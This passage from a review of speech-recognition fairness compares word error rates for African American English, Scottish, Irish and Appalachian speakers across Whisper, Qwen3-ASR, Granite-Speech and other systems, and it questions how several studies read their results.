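The average gap between African American and white speakers was 5 points, or 33%. Apple and Google had gaps of 10 points and IBM had none, although Scott and colleagues describe the disparities as consistent across systems. Each group had four people, so one speaker can change a group's average considerably.

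This gap is much smaller than the 16-point gap in the 2020 audit, but that doesn't show that commercial systems improved. Speakers reading words in a fixed frame can't use AAE grammar, and people usually pronounce words more carefully when they read a list. The researchers ran the tests in 2022, so the results don't cover the systems that these companies sell now.

The counts that Scott and colleagues report give little support to their view that vowel differences, such as pronouncing "pen" like "pin", cause much of the gap. Of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on African American speakers, 13 coincided with one of the three pronunciation features with reported counts, so most of the gap must have other causes.

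### Larger models and language models

Comparing different sizes of the same model tests the effect of scale better than comparing products from different companies. Ginjala and colleagues compared sizes within three model families on Fair-Speech. They also tested whether newer recognizers that pass audio to a large language model replace dialect forms with standard ones, which might happen because the language model has learned mostly from standard written English.

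| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Worst group's WER ÷ best group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 77% | 4.04 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 27% | 3.28 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 9% | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 267% | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 204% | 3.03 |
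| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 139% | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points | 34% | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 59% | 2.28 |

The last column compares the highest and lowest WER among seven ethnic groups. Black speakers had the highest WER with every model, including wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model.

Larger versions made fewer errors on Black speakers in all three families, and the ratio in the last column also fell. The gap between Black and white speakers narrowed in Whisper and Qwen3-ASR but widened in Granite-Speech. By the rule of thumb in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, only the change from Whisper small to large-v3 can be distinguished from random variation between training runs, and only barely.

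A larger model can also do worse on a particular accent. On Indian English from Common Voice, Whisper's WER fell from 17.6% with the small model to 13.2% with the medium one, then rose to 19.0% with large-v3. About half of large-v3's errors were words it had inserted, often by repeating a phrase over and over.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models don't widen the racial gap, because the five systems that use one have ratios of 2.3 to 3.7, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. But the gap in word error rate between Black and white speakers suggests the opposite. It is 34% to 267% of the white speakers' rate in those five systems and 9% to 77% in Whisper.

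This contradiction depends on Whisper's doubtful error rates for white speakers. Veliche and colleagues' measurements of Whisper small give a relative gap of about 280%. If those measurements are right, the newer systems are no worse than Whisper. Fair-Speech is also a weak test of the original worry, because short voice commands probably contain few null copulas for a language model to "correct".

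How a system compresses audio before passing it to the language model may also matter. Qwen3-ASR compresses audio least and had the most even results across accents, but Granite-Speech, which compresses it most, had the lower ratio between ethnic groups. The models also differ in training data, so compression may not have caused either result.

### AAE in role-played phone calls

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct recent comparison of AAE and MAE. The researchers used one online platform to record people with 14 accents acting out calls between customers and agents. The recordings were new, so none of the 12 open models tested could have been trained on them. Results for six of the models appear below, with the average for all 12.

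| Model | General US | AAE | Southern US | Canadian | Gap, AAE and General US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 11.0% | 14.6% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 3.6 points (33%) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.9% | 15.3% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 5.4 points (55%) |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.5% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 3.2 points (43%) |
| Parakeet v3 | 5.5% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 2.6 points (47%) |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 2.1 points (36%) |
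| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 2.2 points (44%) |
| Average of all 12 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 3.0 points (42%) |

All 12 models made more errors on AAE than on General US English. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had a lower WER on AAE than five of the 12 had on General US English, but the relative gap between its WERs on the two varieties was still 44%.

Whisper shows the kind of loss that Metzger and colleagues describe. From large-v2 to large-v3, its average WER across all 14 accents fell from 16.0% to 15.0%, while its WER on AAE rose from 14.6% to 15.3%. The rise is small, and Whisper's results depend heavily on how the recordings are segmented. With hand-marked segments instead of automatic ones, large-v3's average across all accents was 10.7%.

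The AAE group has only ten speakers, and the Canadian results show that differences between individual speakers or their microphones can produce a gap of about 3 points. Canadian English is close to General US English, yet its average WER was almost as high as that of AAE. However, nine of the ten AAE speakers were women, and the 2020 audit found the most errors on Black men, so a gender-balanced group might have had a wider gap.

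### Scottish, Irish and Appalachian English

Recent tests on other native dialects gave conflicting results. In OpenSLR83, recognizers made more errors on Irish readers than on readers from southern England, but all 12 models that Beck and colleagues tested made fewer errors on Irish speakers than on British ones. The Irish readers in OpenSLR83 were all men, while half of the southern English recordings were of women, which could explain part of the difference.

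Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested recognizers for the bank NatWest on spoken questions about personal finances. In eight of 11 setups, the WER was lower for Scottish speakers than for speakers from southern England. The one large exception was Qwen3-ASR 1.7B when it processed the audio in one-second pieces, to imitate live transcription. Its WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and 12.9% for southern English ones, compared with 11.4% and 11.8% when the same model processed whole recordings. A developer can therefore create a gap just by changing how the software feeds in the audio.

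The same model had a WER of 24.3% on Scottish speakers in YouTube conversations collected for *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also has recordings of five other accents. Scottish English was the hardest of the six for 12 of the 15 systems tested. The accent test includes no standard English for comparison, so it can't show how much of the WER is due to dialect. But the NatWest speakers were reading from prompts, and people may use fewer dialect features when they read to a bank's software than when they talk to each other.

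For Appalachian English, the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026) describes a comparison of people reading aloud in eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania. A recognizer got fewer vowels right for the Tennessee speakers, and half of its errors on their speech involved a shift in how Southerners pronounce vowels. A brief check suggests that a newer system makes these errors too.
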